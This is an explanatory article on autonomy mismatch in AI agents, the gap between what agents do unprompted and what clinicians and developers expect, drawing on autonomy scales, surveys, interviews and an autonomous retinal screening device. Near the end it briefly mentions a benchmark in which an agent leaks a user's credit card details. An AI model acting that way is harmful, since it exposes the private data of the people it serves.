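# When an AI agent's autonomy does not match what its professional users expect

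## What is AI agent autonomy, and when does it fail to match expectations?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, for instance by placing an order in a patient's record or changing a file in a software project. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement. Professionals who work with agents, such as doctors and programmers, form expectations about how much an agent will do by itself and how much it will leave to them, and those expectations can be wrong. An agent may book a scan that the doctor wanted to consider first, or wait for a signature while the doctor assumes the scan is already booked. Both are cases of autonomy mismatch, a gap between what the professional expects the agent to do without asking and what it does.

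Part of the difficulty is that the word "agent" has no widely accepted definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents*. The two definitions they quote from leading companies would lead users to expect different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which suggests finished work. Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own processes and use of tools, which leaves open how often they come back to the user. Lassiter and Bent connect the lack of a clear definition with a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, whose participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own part was. Some misjudged when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it, a habit the researchers called "prompt gambling".

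Medical usage is somewhat stricter. Ardic (2026), who reviewed the literature on clinical agents, distinguishes an agent from older decision support by its ability to plan towards a goal, work with tools and adapt its actions to intermediate results. Memory is optional. Ardic treats human oversight as a safeguard for clinical use rather than a capability of the agent, so the same agent could run under close supervision on one ward and almost none on another.

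### Autonomy and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its account on the separation between capability and autonomy. Capability is how well an agent performs, while the paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It argues that developers can choose that extent deliberately without changing the model, its tools or its surroundings. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined job. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the available tools. In its example, an agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy because it works through large volumes of sums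 in the background unsupervised.

The distinction is sound but harder to maintain in practice, as their own proposal for measuring autonomy shows. They would run an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add user involvement round by round until the agent passes some threshold of accuracy. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. An agent that never asks for help but gets half its tasks wrong would therefore be rated low in autonomy, even though it acted alone throughout. The test measures how much help an agent needs, while a clinician mostly wants to know how much help it will ask for. She can watch an agent read scans well and still not know whether it will order the next scan by itself.

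### Permitted, exercised, expected and preferred autonomy

An AI agent's "autonomy" can mean at least four things. Permitted autonomy is what the agent's settings, access rights and rules allow it to do without asking. Exercised autonomy is what it actually does without asking. Expected autonomy is what the professional believes it will do without asking, and preferred autonomy is what the professional would like it to do without asking.

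Suppose a hospital allows an agent to send appointment reminders and rebook missed visits. The agent sends the reminders on its own but checks with a nurse before each rebooking. A nurse who has just joined believes it does neither, but would be glad if it did both. Permitted and preferred autonomy therefore cover both actions, exercised autonomy covers only the reminders, and expected autonomy covers neither. The only mismatch in the sense used here is between exercised and expected autonomy, because the agent sends reminders without the nurse knowing. The nurse would also prefer that the agent rebook visits without asking. That disappointment may be a reason to change the agent's behaviour, but it is not a mismatch, because the nurse never expected the agent to rebook visits on its own.

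Let X be the set of actions that an agent takes without asking, and E the set that the professional believes it takes without asking. A mismatch exists whenever the two sets differ. The agent does more than the professional expected if some actions are in X but not E, and less if some are in E but not X. The same agent can do both. Whether an action was good does not affect whether it is a mismatch, so an agent can surprise its user by doing the right thing, or make a terrible mistake while acting as freely as everybody expected.

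### From undersea vehicles to AI agents

The idea that autonomy comes in degrees is much older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could work, murky water and signal delays made remote control clumsy, and no robot could do the work entirely alone. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and steps in from time to time. On one experimental system at MIT at the time, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box, then replay them with a single button. Pulling on the control stick or pressing stop returned control of the arm to the operator.

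Engineers remember the report mainly for its ten-level scale, which runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing the whole job. Near the middle of the scale, the computer acts if the person approves, and one level up it acts unless the person stops it in time. Much of the current debate about clinical agents concerns the difference between these two levels.

A single ladder of automation levels gives a whole system one number, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) considered too coarse. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they divided a system's work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), each with its own level. A system could thus collect and analyse images without human help but leave a doctor to choose and carry out the treatment. They also stressed that automation changes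 what people do as well as replacing some of it, so they judged any proposed level first by its effect on the human operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. They considered reliability and the consequences of a wrong action second.

Feng and colleagues kept the idea of levels but defined their five levels by the user's role. They illustrated each level with the same request, from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and kept the agent's model and tools constant. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research, and the agent offers search terms, summaries and code snippets when the user wants them. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who edits the agent's draft plan, divides the work with the agent and can take over any part. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives feedback and preferences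 while the agent leads. The consultant may pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take control. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it hits an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential step, such as using a password. At level 5, the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies by risk the agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts all five roles and requires stricter governance at the higher levels. The roles are useful for studying expectations because they describe autonomy from the user's point of view. Product names are a poor substitute. For example, OpenAI once sold an agent called Operator, but Feng and colleagues note that it belongs at level 2, where the user is a collaborator.

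### Five clinical levels

The user's overall role in a piece of work is still only a rough guide to their role in any single action. In medicine the single action often matters most, and *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale based on it. At A0 (informational support), the system supplies information. At A1 (advisory decision support), it recommends. At A2 (human-confirmed execution), it prepares an action that takes effect once a person confirms it. At A3 (bounded delegated action), it acts within set limits without a person confirming each case. A4 is adaptive autonomous management. The level depends chiefly on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a human has authorised it for the particular patient.

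The same agent can rank quite differently on the two scales. An agent might gather a patient's records, plan tests and draft the orders without help, then ask for a signature. Its user is an approver, which is level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The orders are at A2, the middle of Liu and Liu's range, because nothing reaches the patient until someone signs. Neither rating is wrong, but hospital staff who were told the agent is "highly autonomous" would have a different idea of it from staff who were told it is "human-confirmed".

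Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 on the clinical scale the action-enablement boundary. Below it, the system gives advice, and a clinician who follows the advice has to write the order herself. Above it, the system prepares an executable order for the clinician to check, and Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation for the particular case before anyone releases it. Any slip in the draft, such as a wrong date or the wrong side of the body, will go through unless she catches it, whereas at A1 she would have had to make the slip herself or copy it. The requirement that authorisation be informed matters because a click looks the same in the log whether or not the person has read the draft.

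The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the agent may act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. Someone has given permission in advance for a class of cases, and any check of an individual case comes after the action. If the clinician does nothing, the action does not happen at A2 but goes ahead at A3. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws the same line between drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously, and it argues that oversight matters most before high-consequence or irreversible actions.

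Legislators have begun to use similar distinctions. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on 24 November 2026. The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision", so this class would include everything up to A2. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action, so it resembles A3. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

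### Why a product has no single level

Liu and Liu assign an autonomy level to each pair of task and action, within the workflow where the hospital uses it. The same software may send reminders at A3, prepare orders at A2 and comment on a diagnosis at A1, and an average of these levels would not be useful to a clinician. The workflow matters because a hospital can change the level without changing the software. If one hospital holds every drafted order until a doctor signs it, and another releases drafts automatically if nobody objects within a day, the first runs the agent at A2 and the second at A3. A doctor who moves from the first hospital to the second will see the same screens and wrongly expect drafts to wait for a signature.

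Several other medical schemes also avoid giving a whole system one autonomy level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* classifies each function of a system separately, according to who may execute it and who must approve it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in care, calls for reporting on four dimensions, because one label can hide large differences in who approves the risky steps and who remains accountable. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose systems that act alone on some patients' cases and only support the clinician on the rest. Even a single task, such as reading one type of scan, would then have no fixed level, so the clinician would need to know which group each patient belongs to.

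Liu and Liu attach two documents to their levels, an "automation scope of practice" that records permissions and an "autonomy safety case" that ties them to evidence. They say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given action, and do not treat reaching a higher level as a goal. They add that independent evaluation must still establish whether different people would give the same system the same level. This is a serious gap, because the scale could help staff share expectations, but not if two departments classify the same agent differently.

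### One abnormal scan at five levels

Suppose a patient has a chest CT after a fall. The scan shows no fractures, but it shows a small nodule in one lung, and the radiologist's report recommends another CT in six months. Most such nodules are harmless, but a few are early cancers, so someone has to make sure the second scan happens. The clinic uses an agent to arrange follow-up.

| Level | What the agent does | What the clinician must do before the patient has a date |
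|---|---|---|
| A0 | Finds the report and shows it next to the clinic's guideline on nodules | Decide on follow-up, write the order, arrange the booking and tell the patient |
| A1 | Recommends a repeat CT in six months for this patient and gives reasons | Agree, then write the order, arrange the booking and tell the patient |
| A2 | Prepares the order, a proposed appointment and a letter, and holds all of them | Read them and authorise them for this patient |
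| A3 | Places the order, books the appointment and sends the letter, if the case is within written limits | Nothing |
| A4 | Does the same, then reads the next report and revises the plan over the following years | Nothing, for this scan or later ones |

At A3, what the agent may do depends largely on the limits the clinic sets. The clinic might delegate follow-up only for adults with no history of cancer whose nodule is within a certain size range and whose report specifies a follow-up interval. A patient who once had breast cancer would fall outside those limits, so the agent would have to escalate the case to a person. At A4, the agent's authority extends over time and changes with what it finds. It could shorten the interval if the nodule grew or end the follow-up if it did not, and a clinician who checked after two years might find a plan that no human had drawn up.

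Suppose that the agent works at A3 but the clinician believes it works at A2. On Friday afternoon a notice appears on her screen that reads "Follow-up CT, six months." She takes it for a draft and leaves it until Monday, because she wants to ask another hospital for an older scan. If the nodule was already there years ago and has not grown, the patient may not need the second CT at all. By Monday the order is in place, and the patient has spent the weekend with a letter about a spot on the lung that no doctor has explained. The agent stayed within its permission and, judged by the radiologist's report, did nothing wrong, but the clinician thought she still had a decision to make.

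Suppose instead that the agent works at A1. The same notice appears, and this time she clicks "agree" at once. She expects the click to release an order the agent has prepared, as it would at A2, but it only records that she accepts the recommendation, and no order exists. If she notices, she spends a few minutes writing one. Otherwise, six months pass and no scan takes place. A missing order is harder to notice than an unexpected one, and possibly more dangerous. An unexpected order leaves an entry in the record, and the patient may telephone to ask about it, but a missing order leaves nothing to find unless the clinic keeps a separate list of follow-ups that are due.

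### Why high stakes matter

Programmers meet the same two surprises, but they can often undo the damage by restoring an earlier version of a file. Mistakes in medicine are harder to undo. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a companion article on AI that takes part in physical care, divides the recoverability of a failure into four parts: whether someone can detect it, whether someone can interrupt it, whether the clinic can reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences stay bounded. Liu and Liu have machines that move patients in mind, but the questions apply equally well to the follow-up agent. A CT booked in error is easy to detect and cancel. The letter is easy to detect, but nobody can unsend it. The missing scan is hard to detect, and if the nodule is a cancer, the failure may also be impossible to interrupt, reverse, compensate for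 or contain.

Confining an agent to clerical work doesn't help much either. An opinion piece in Medical Device Network imagines an agent that books a patient with new swelling in one leg for an ultrasound the following week. The agent has completed the scheduling task, but if the swelling comes from a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, the appointment may be too late. A manager who gave the agent A3 authority over "appointments" would have unintentionally delegated a judgement of urgency.

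The other reason is that a named professional has to answer for what happens. Feng and colleagues consider their lowest level, with the user as operator, well suited to high-stakes expert work, partly because it is unclear who is accountable when the user is absent. According to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026), China's guidelines hold humans ultimately accountable, leave the final decision to doctors, and prohibit using an AI output as a final diagnosis. Doctors can follow such rules only if they know which decisions they still have to make. In the example, the doctor was wrong about that both times, once because the agent had already acted and once because it had prepared nothing for her to sign.

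## How much independent action do professionals want an agent to take?

Most professionals surveyed want AI to do much of the work but leave the final decision to them. American workers, Microsoft developers and British general practitioners (GPs) all lean this way, though researchers asked the question differently each time and opinions vary widely within each group. Respondents were describing how much autonomy they want AI to have, not what they expect a particular agent to do.

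### American workers and the Human Agency Scale

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks. They took the tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and kept only those that people can do on a computer, so the survey covers little bedside care. Each worker first described their working day in a short spoken interview, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. A group of 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks by what AI could do at the time.

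Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, on which a higher number means more human involvement and less autonomy for the agent. At H1, the agent handles the task entirely on its own. At H2, it needs minimal human input to do its best work. At H3, the human and agent are equal partners who do better together than either would alone. At H4, the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully, and at H5 it needs a human involved throughout to function at all.

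In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers wanted H3 more often than any other level. Shao and colleagues compared the workers' majority choice for each task with the experts' choice, and the two matched on 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and less on the remaining quarter or so. According to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, on 16.4% of tasks the workers' choice was two levels above the experts', the same gap as between an equal partnership and an agent that works alone.

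Professionals and experts disagreed most widely about some jobs in which mistakes are expensive or dangerous. Power distributors and dispatchers, who control the flow of electricity through the grid, mostly chose H4 while the experts mostly chose H3, and no other occupation's answers differed so much from the experts'. Financial examiners also mostly chose H4, although the experts thought an agent could do most of their tasks alone. Lawyers favoured H3 and the experts H2. Aerospace engineers favoured H3 and the experts H5, so people in safety-critical work do not always want more control than the experts think they need. These results are tentative because only ten people answered for each of power dispatching, financial examination and aerospace engineering.

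The scale also may not measure what workers want. Shao and colleagues asked them "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete the task effectively. A payroll clerk who thinks AI is bad at payroll will give a high number even if she would love to stop doing it. The researchers avoided this problem in another question, which asked how much workers would want AI to do the whole task if it could. The average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. Tax preparers gave the maximum score of 5 to scheduling appointments with clients, while editors gave 1.6 to writing articles and other text. Part of the gap between workers and experts is therefore probably doubt about what AI can do rather than a wish to keep control. The interviews support this, since the most common fear workers voiced about AI was that it would be inaccurate or unreliable.

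The expert ratings date from January to May 2025, and AI capabilities have improved a lot since then. For example, the experts thought that most of a mathematician's tasks needed continuous human involvement, which would be hard to defend today. If they rated the tasks again, they would presumably choose lower levels of human involvement for many of them, and the gap would widen unless the workers' answers had changed too.

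Even the task is a poor guide to what a particular worker wants. After Shao and colleagues accounted for workers' demographics and attitudes to AI, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in the desire for automation. Two lawyers may well disagree about automating the same task, and a company that set one level of autonomy for all lawyers would disappoint many of them.

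### Where software developers draw the line

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, looked for the highest level of autonomy that 448 Microsoft developers would accept. For each kind of work, they used two open questions to ask where the developers wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted the written answers into five levels by fixed rules and a majority vote, and two researchers who recoded a sample agreed closely with the result.

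At L1, AI has no role. At L2, AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work. At L3, AI may produce the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it. At L4, AI decides and acts by default, and the developer can veto the result. At L5, AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement. The step from L2 to L3 closely matches Liu and Liu's action-enablement boundary for clinical actions. The step from L3 to L4, where approval becomes optional, resembles their delegation boundary.

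The median answer was L3. Of 1,535 answers, each about one task, 74% were at L3 or below, 10% reached L4 (automation with a veto) and 16% reached L5 (full automation). It is a little odd that L5 was more common than L4. Some developers may not want to watch a job they have handed over. But developers writing only a sentence or two in a survey may also leave out safeguards they would insist on in practice. One developer imagined tests that a product manager could specify before "AI handles it", and this counted as L5.

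The level of autonomy developers accepted depended heavily on the type of work. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means developers were more willing to accept higher autonomy for that type of work than for development work, and a ratio below 1 means they were less willing.

| Type of work | Median accepted level | Odds ratio | What developers said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development (coding, fixing bugs) | L3 | 1 (baseline) | AI may write code that they can follow, correct and approve |
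| Quality and risk (testing, code review, security) | L3 | 1.67 | AI may generate tests and scan for security risks, but many want to approve code reviews |
| Infrastructure and operations | L3 | 0.79 (no clear difference) | AI may set up the pipelines that build and release software |
| Design and planning | L2 | 0.42 | AI may support the work but should not lead it |
| Meta-work (mentoring, learning, communication, documentation) | L2 | 0.33 | AI may draft and proofread messages, but mentoring is for people |

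Choudhuri and colleagues also asked the developers how valuable and demanding each task was, how far they identified with it and how accountable they felt for it. Only identification predicted the overall level of autonomy they accepted. Developers who identified strongly with a task accepted less, and one did not want AI to write all the code for a design "because I enjoy coding". At the first step, letting AI produce the work, developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to agree (odds ratio 0.82). At the second, making their own approval optional, those who identified with the task were less willing (0.78) and those who found it demanding were more willing (1.20).

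Developers with more experience of AI tools also accepted higher autonomy, as did those more comfortable with risk. Years spent building software and enthusiasm for new technology made no clear difference. All these measures and the type of work together account for only about 7% of the variation in the answers. Adding each developer's general leaning toward more or less autonomy raises the figure to 49%, so much depends on the individual, as it did among the American workers.

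The sample has limits. Choudhuri and colleagues invited 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses. After other quality checks, they dropped 412 people, almost half of those remaining, because their written answers had no substance. People who bother to write about where AI should stop may have firmer views than their colleagues. And since Microsoft encourages its staff to use AI, developers elsewhere may well set stricter limits.

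### What clinicians want to keep

*Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (Cooper, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 GPs, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians in the English West Midlands about patients with several long-term conditions. Most participants discussed an invented patient who needs an antidepressant that will not interfere with her other medicines or worsen her other illnesses. The researchers asked how they would choose one, and then how they would use an AI tool that presented the best options. Sixteen of the 20 said that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision the tool advises.

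The agreement is strong, but it concerns a tool that only gives advice (A1 on Liu and Liu's scale). The interviews do not show whether the same people would let an agent draft the prescription for signature (A2), or renew a prescription for a drug that Janet had taken safely for years (A3). "Oversight" could mean approval before either action, or it could mean that the renewal is only reviewed afterwards. The developers' scale is more helpful here because it separates a required signature from an optional veto.

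*Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) comes slightly closer to studying work with an agent, since its participants used a working system. Sixteen health professionals who specialise in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling reviewed a year of invented activity, sleep and blood pressure data for each of several fictional patients. A language model wrote summaries of the data for half of these patients. The participants adjusted each patient's exercise plan, then explored more data through a chat interface that could draw charts on request. They broadly agreed that AI should assist professionals, not replace them. Several said it could offer tips on physical activity but should not prescribe exercise, which requires screening and expertise. Others were keener, and one wanted to ask the system to redo a patient's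 programme because the patient had decided to play football once a week. The prototype only summarised and charted data, so the participants' views on prescribing were about a system they had not used.

In both studies, the preferred level depends on the user's expertise. Two of the exercise specialists thought AI support would help doctors with less training in the specialists' field. In Cooper and colleagues' study, more than half of the less independent prescribers, such as trainee GPs and nurses, expected to consult the tool when they would otherwise have asked a senior colleague. But one GP worried about physician associates (staff who assess patients but are not doctors) using it, because they might not take a full enough history or be able to judge the answer. Less experienced staff may therefore welcome more help from AI while their seniors think they should rely on it least.

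Other evidence on clinicians is mostly similar. All the physicians interviewed for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* opposed AI replacing them as decision-makers, some because the law holds them accountable. In Kenya, 26 of the 33 health workers surveyed in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* rated human oversight of AI recommendations very or extremely important, although 30 found the tool useful. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes interviewees who wanted oversight even of documentation.

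*Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a nationwide survey of 2,708 physicians, found that 65.8% put their own autonomy above the clinical efficacy of an AI model when forced to choose. They may have doubted that a model could be effective for a patient it had misunderstood. Taken literally, however, their answer means that most would keep control even if some patients did worse, so a hospital should not treat clinicians' preferences as the only guide to how much an agent may do.

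Clinicians want to hand over some tasks. An AI expert interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* said that radiologists dislike the slow work of measuring tumours on scans and would like a tool to do it entirely independently. This evidence is second-hand, and health professionals in the same study disagreed about full automation. Two thought it could be acceptable in some circumstances, and two said that clinicians should make the final decision.

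### Which tasks people guard

People often cite high stakes as a reason for wanting control, but stakes seem to matter less than one might expect. How much developers valued a task did not predict how much autonomy they would accept, and they were most willing to grant autonomy in testing and security, where a failure can be serious. The American workers rated their tasks on several features, including uncertainty and high-stakes decisions, but the H5 tasks stood out for how much they depended on communication with other people.

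One explanation is that the consequences of an AI error depend on what other safeguards are in place. An automated test that misses a bug leaves the team no worse off than having no test, as long as people keep looking for bugs themselves. Design has no comparable safeguard, and the developers saw design decisions as hard to reverse. One warned that a misjudgement at that stage could derail a whole project. Reversibility might therefore explain the pattern better than stakes do, but this is a conjecture because none of these studies measured reversibility separately.

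The need for judgement recurs more clearly. In the physician survey, 73.7% named cases with standard treatment guidelines as a suitable place to start with AI prescribing, and 55.2% named decisions on whether to extend a current therapy. In both situations, someone has already done much of the difficult thinking. The GPs treating patients like Janet often have to work outside the guidelines, because each guideline covers one disease and the advice conflicts. They took pride in doing this well, and half of Cooper and colleagues' participants described their skill in picking up cues that a computer would miss. But complexity also makes help attractive. In the physician survey, 44.2% wanted AI prescribing to start with decisions that involve many variables, and one GP told Cooper and colleagues that AI becomes more important as decisions become more complex.

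Professional identity is perhaps the most consistent feature. It was the only one of the four appraisals that predicted the developers' overall limits. The American workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, editors wanted to go on writing, and the exercise specialists objected most firmly to AI prescribing exercise. Identity is hard to separate from judgement, because people tend to be proud of the work that takes the most skill. The distinction still matters for design, because an agent that became much better at prescribing exercise would ease worries about its judgement but might make the specialists more protective of their role.

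### Preferences and behaviour

None of these studies tracked what people let an agent do at work. Shao and colleagues indirectly compared their survey results with records of how people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use. This suggests that workers can want automation without using AI much. The evidence is weak because the records cover a chatbot rather than agents that act, the users were not the people surveyed, and an occupation's share of use also depends on how many people work in it.

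Workload may be a better reason to expect a difference. Developers with demanding tasks were more willing to give up their right of approval, and one who wanted AI to take over coding said they loved coding but had "simply too much work to do". The survey questioned each developer only once, so it cannot show that the same person would relax their limits in a busy week, but that seems likely. In medicine, the pressure is constant. Sixteen of Cooper and colleagues' participants said an AI tool must be quick and simple to use, and sixteen wanted human oversight of its advice. Careful oversight takes time that a GP with ten minutes per patient may not have.

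A clinician can also keep the final decision but do little checking. One GP told Cooper and colleagues that he would not double-check the tool's advice, because checking would defeat its purpose. A trainee said she would prefer to check for herself. In the cardiac study, one participant valued the human side of care that AI could not replace and feared that AI would make colleagues lazy. But the same participant would consider using the chat interface and no longer looking at the patient's raw data.

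## How do professionals judge what an agent will do on its own, and why do they misjudge it?

A professional who knows exactly how much she wants an agent to do can still misjudge how much it will do on its own. She has rarely seen the agent's settings, so she relies on other cues: what the vendor calls the product and promises about it, its interface, how similar tools behave, how well it performed last time, and whether a regulator or her hospital has approved it. These cues give her some information, but much of it is about what the agent can do, or what it may do elsewhere, rather than what it will do in her own work.

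### The word "agentic"

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Gabriela Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop healthcare AI, fit it into hospital workflows, or use it. The video interviews took place between August and December 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Each began with the interviewee's own definition of an agentic system.

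Developers defined such a system by its technical abilities, such as planning, splitting up tasks, remembering and using tools. People closer to patient care defined it more narrowly, as automating a workflow "with concrete steps". A physician who also does AI research had heard the word used both for systems that act in the world and for groups of specialized algorithms that work together. Another interviewee would not apply it to most healthcare AI, because most products do only one thing. A professor of medicine called it a buzzword, and joked that whatever this year's systems cannot do becomes part of next year's definition.

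Both the developers' definition and the clinical one leave open whether a person must approve an action. A program that plans a patient's tests and drafts the orders is agentic in the developers' sense, even if a doctor must sign the orders before anything happens. A program that texts every patient two days before an appointment does no planning, but it acts hundreds of times a day without anyone's approval. A nurse who judged the two programs' autonomy by how agentic they sounded would wrongly conclude that the first is more autonomous.

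There is little evidence about clinicians themselves. The paper presents only two of its 20 interviewees as clinical end users, a nurse practitioner and a medical student, although some of the others were also physicians. It illustrates the clinical definition with a quotation from a doctoral student in biomedical data science. The interviews show that people who build and study healthcare AI disagree about the term, but they provide much less evidence of what a ward nurse understands by it. Several interviewees found the term unfamiliar or artificial, so some clinicians may not attach any particular expectation to it.

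### What vendors promise

Nearly all the interviewees said that healthcare agents were marketed differently from how they were used. Vendors advertised autonomous clinical reasoning, but the systems the interviewees knew worked under constant human oversight. One clinical AI researcher called current systems "0% autonomous". Another interviewee described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses. The assistant cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. A doctor who believed the advertising would expect such products to do more on their own than they do.

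Aránguiz Dias and colleagues collected reports from people in the field and did not watch any system at work. "There's always a physician in the loop" expresses an expectation about autonomy. It may be accurate, or it may describe the official procedure on wards where doctors have stopped reading what they sign.

Consumer marketing is no more informative. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) sorted 102 products marketed as AI agents into three advertised uses: operating other software for the user, making things such as slides or websites, and researching a question and recommending an answer. It included any product sold under the label, whether or not the software could act. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the word "agent" whether a product will spend her money or only recommend a hotel.

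This marketing probably raises people's expectations, but neither study tested whether it does. A proper test would give two similar groups of clinicians different descriptions of the same agent, then ask each group what they expect it to do without checking with them first. The interviewees in the healthcare study were mostly insiders who distrusted the advertising, so it may mislead them less than it misleads others.

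### The autonomous eye test

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. No clinician has to interpret the images or the result. IDx-DR is a counterexample to the conclusion Aránguiz Dias and colleagues draw from their interviews, that fully autonomous AI systems do not exist in clinical care.

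Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the four pictures are good enough, and if they are not, the system advises staff to use dilating drops. Separate detectors then look for the typical lesions, and another algorithm combines their outputs. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the system either reports more than mild retinopathy and advises referring the patient to an eye care professional, or reports a negative result and advises screening again in 12 months.

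Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of an expert reading centre, which used better photographs and a second type of scan. Among the 819 participants with complete results, the system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The authors include the system's maker, but they set the performance targets in advance and discussed them with the FDA.

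Software was already reading medical images without a doctor seven years before the interviews. Its maker has reported that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and competitors have followed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of another such system in over 1,200 patients.

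Perhaps the interviewees overlooked these devices because they were thinking of agents built on language models. An eye test that does one job and makes no plans hardly counts as agentic, so the label may have led experts in the field to miss one of the most autonomous products in medicine.

How autonomous the device is depends on the result. After a positive result, someone still has to refer the patient, so the software has analysed the images by itself but only recommended an action. On Liu and Liu's clinical scale this would be A1, or A3 if the clinic's system sent the referral automatically. After a negative result, the patient can go home and wait a year without anyone else doing anything, so the software has in effect made the decision. The interviewees were right if "fully autonomous" means that software runs a patient's whole care with no human involved, but that definition is too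 strict to help a doctor who wants to know whether anyone has looked at the images.

The broad claim has become harder to defend in 2026, since Utah has tested an AI agent that renews prescriptions. Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that the Federation of State Medical Boards now wants tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, in late 2025, these 20 people knew of no deployed agent that made open-ended clinical judgements without a doctor.

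### What approval covers

Official approval is a better cue than advertising because a regulator has examined evidence before granting it. It can still mislead a clinician who knows that a product is approved but not what it is approved for. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" here means that no physician reviews the images at the point of care. The device picks out patients for referral and does not make a final diagnosis.

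A GP who thinks of the system as an autonomous eye examination might take a negative result to mean that the eyes are healthy. In the trial, the system did not flag six of the 11 participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 who had signs of possible macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. These numbers are too small to give reliable rates, and Abràmoff and colleagues did not design the trial to measure them. The system had not failed at its task, which was to look for one disease. But the GP would assume that it had also checked for others, when neither the software nor any person had done so.

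Approval also doesn't determine how much a clinic lets the device do. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes results going straight into the record from the same device, under its later name, LumineticsCore. Another clinic may have a doctor look at each result first.

### Watching an agent do well

Professionals also judge an agent by how well they have seen it perform, although capability is a poor guide to autonomy. An agent that has done well looks like one that can be left alone, but one good result may not even show how well it will do next time. The professor of medicine in the healthcare interviews had asked a set of cooperating agents, more than once, which clinical trials the same patient could join. Sometimes the answer was four trials and sometimes none. A doctor who had tried the system only once would have formed a firm impression from one of those answers.

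Published test scores mostly don't measure what an agent will do on its own. An earlier review by several of the same researchers found that 83% of evaluations of agents measured technical correctness, while only 30% covered human-centred factors and 5% covered behaviour over long periods. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* also cites a web benchmark that gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. Someone using that score can't tell whether an agent tends to hold back or go ahead, which is what they most need to know to predict its behaviour.

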